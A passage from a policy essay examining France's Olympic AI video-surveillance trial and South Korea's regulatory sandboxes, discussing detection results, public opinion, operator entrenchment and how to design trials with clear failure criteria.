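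The amendment also seems to cover the use of data more than their collection. A robot company that has lawfully filmed a street could train its software on the original pictures. A hospital that films unconscious patients may still need separate permission to record them, because the data must have been collected lawfully.

Parliament passed the amendment only fifteen weeks after the two exemptions of 6 May, so those trials can hardly have supplied much evidence for it. Earlier exemptions may have, since robot developers and anti-phone-fraud services were already using the scheme. Kwon judges an experiment by whether it leaves enough evidence to write the next rule. South Korea's government issued common guidelines for its sandboxes in 2025 because unclear measures of success and slow legal changes kept causing problems.

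### Learning or getting used to it

The best argument for temporary laws is that legislators can learn from a trial while the law limits how the technology is used. The French trial showed that this kind of software detects trespassers fairly well but detects fires very badly, which the manufacturers' laboratory tests could not have shown. The limits also had some effect. During the Olympics, a stone marten repeatedly damaged fibre-optic cables at night. The Paris police, who did not yet know the cause, considered using the software to find it but decided that the law probably did not allow this. Officers identified the animal by watching the recordings themselves.

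Without the law, cities might have kept using such software with no common limits. Some apparently did so despite the law, since the committee called for an end to uses outside the trial.

Opponents reply that a trial makes surveillance seem normal whatever its results. La Quadrature du Net told the committee that the Games were a pretext and that each step would make the next one easier, eventually leading to face recognition. The CNIL had already warned in 2019 that experiments must not be a way to accustom people to intrusive surveillance.

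The evidence that the trial changed public opinion is weak. In a survey of 1,005 people for the committee in December 2024, 81% supported AI cameras that spot dangerous situations without recognising anyone, and 76% supported cameras that do recognise people. But 90% supported ordinary security cameras, and nobody had asked the same people before the trial. Only one in five said they knew exactly what the trial was. The posters announcing it were often too small to notice, and just 32 people looked at SNCF's web page about it during the Olympics. A trial that so few people noticed can hardly have got the public used to the cameras. Many people do share the worry, though, as 62% of those surveyed expected AI to make general surveillance commonplace.

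The organisations running the software seem to have got used to it much faster. RATP wanted it to detect fights and track individuals without biometric data as well, and asked for permanent permission to use it in some places. One RATP employee wanted to use it against unlicensed street vendors, which has little to do with terrorism. These organisations had trained staff, bought servers and worked out procedures, and the ministry listened to them. This is an early stage of the entrenchment that Collingridge described, when it is still fairly easy to reverse.

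Inconclusive results also help a practice continue if legislators treat them as a reason to extend the trial. A poorly designed test then has a better chance of renewal than a good test with a bad result. To avoid this, legislators could decide in advance that the permission for each type of event lapses unless the evidence meets a set standard. They could also allow an extension only to fill a specific gap in the data.

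France had not defined any result that would end its trial, and the committee said it was not responsible for deciding whether to end, extend or keep the system. That is proper in a democracy, but Parliament could have told the committee which results it would consider a failure. Fire and fall detection would have failed by almost any reasonable standard. Yet the renewal Riotton described kept the same terms, so both would stay on the list unless the government changed the decree.

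In South Korea, officials can stop an exempted project if it endangers people or breaks its conditions. A project that is harmless but useless is harder to deal with. For the delivery robots, a good test would compare software trained on original video with software trained on blurred video. If both avoided pedestrians equally well, the developers would not need recognisable faces. For the trauma unit, the most useful figure may be how many patients refuse consent once they wake up. If a third refused, filming first and asking later would be hard to defend, however well the system worked.
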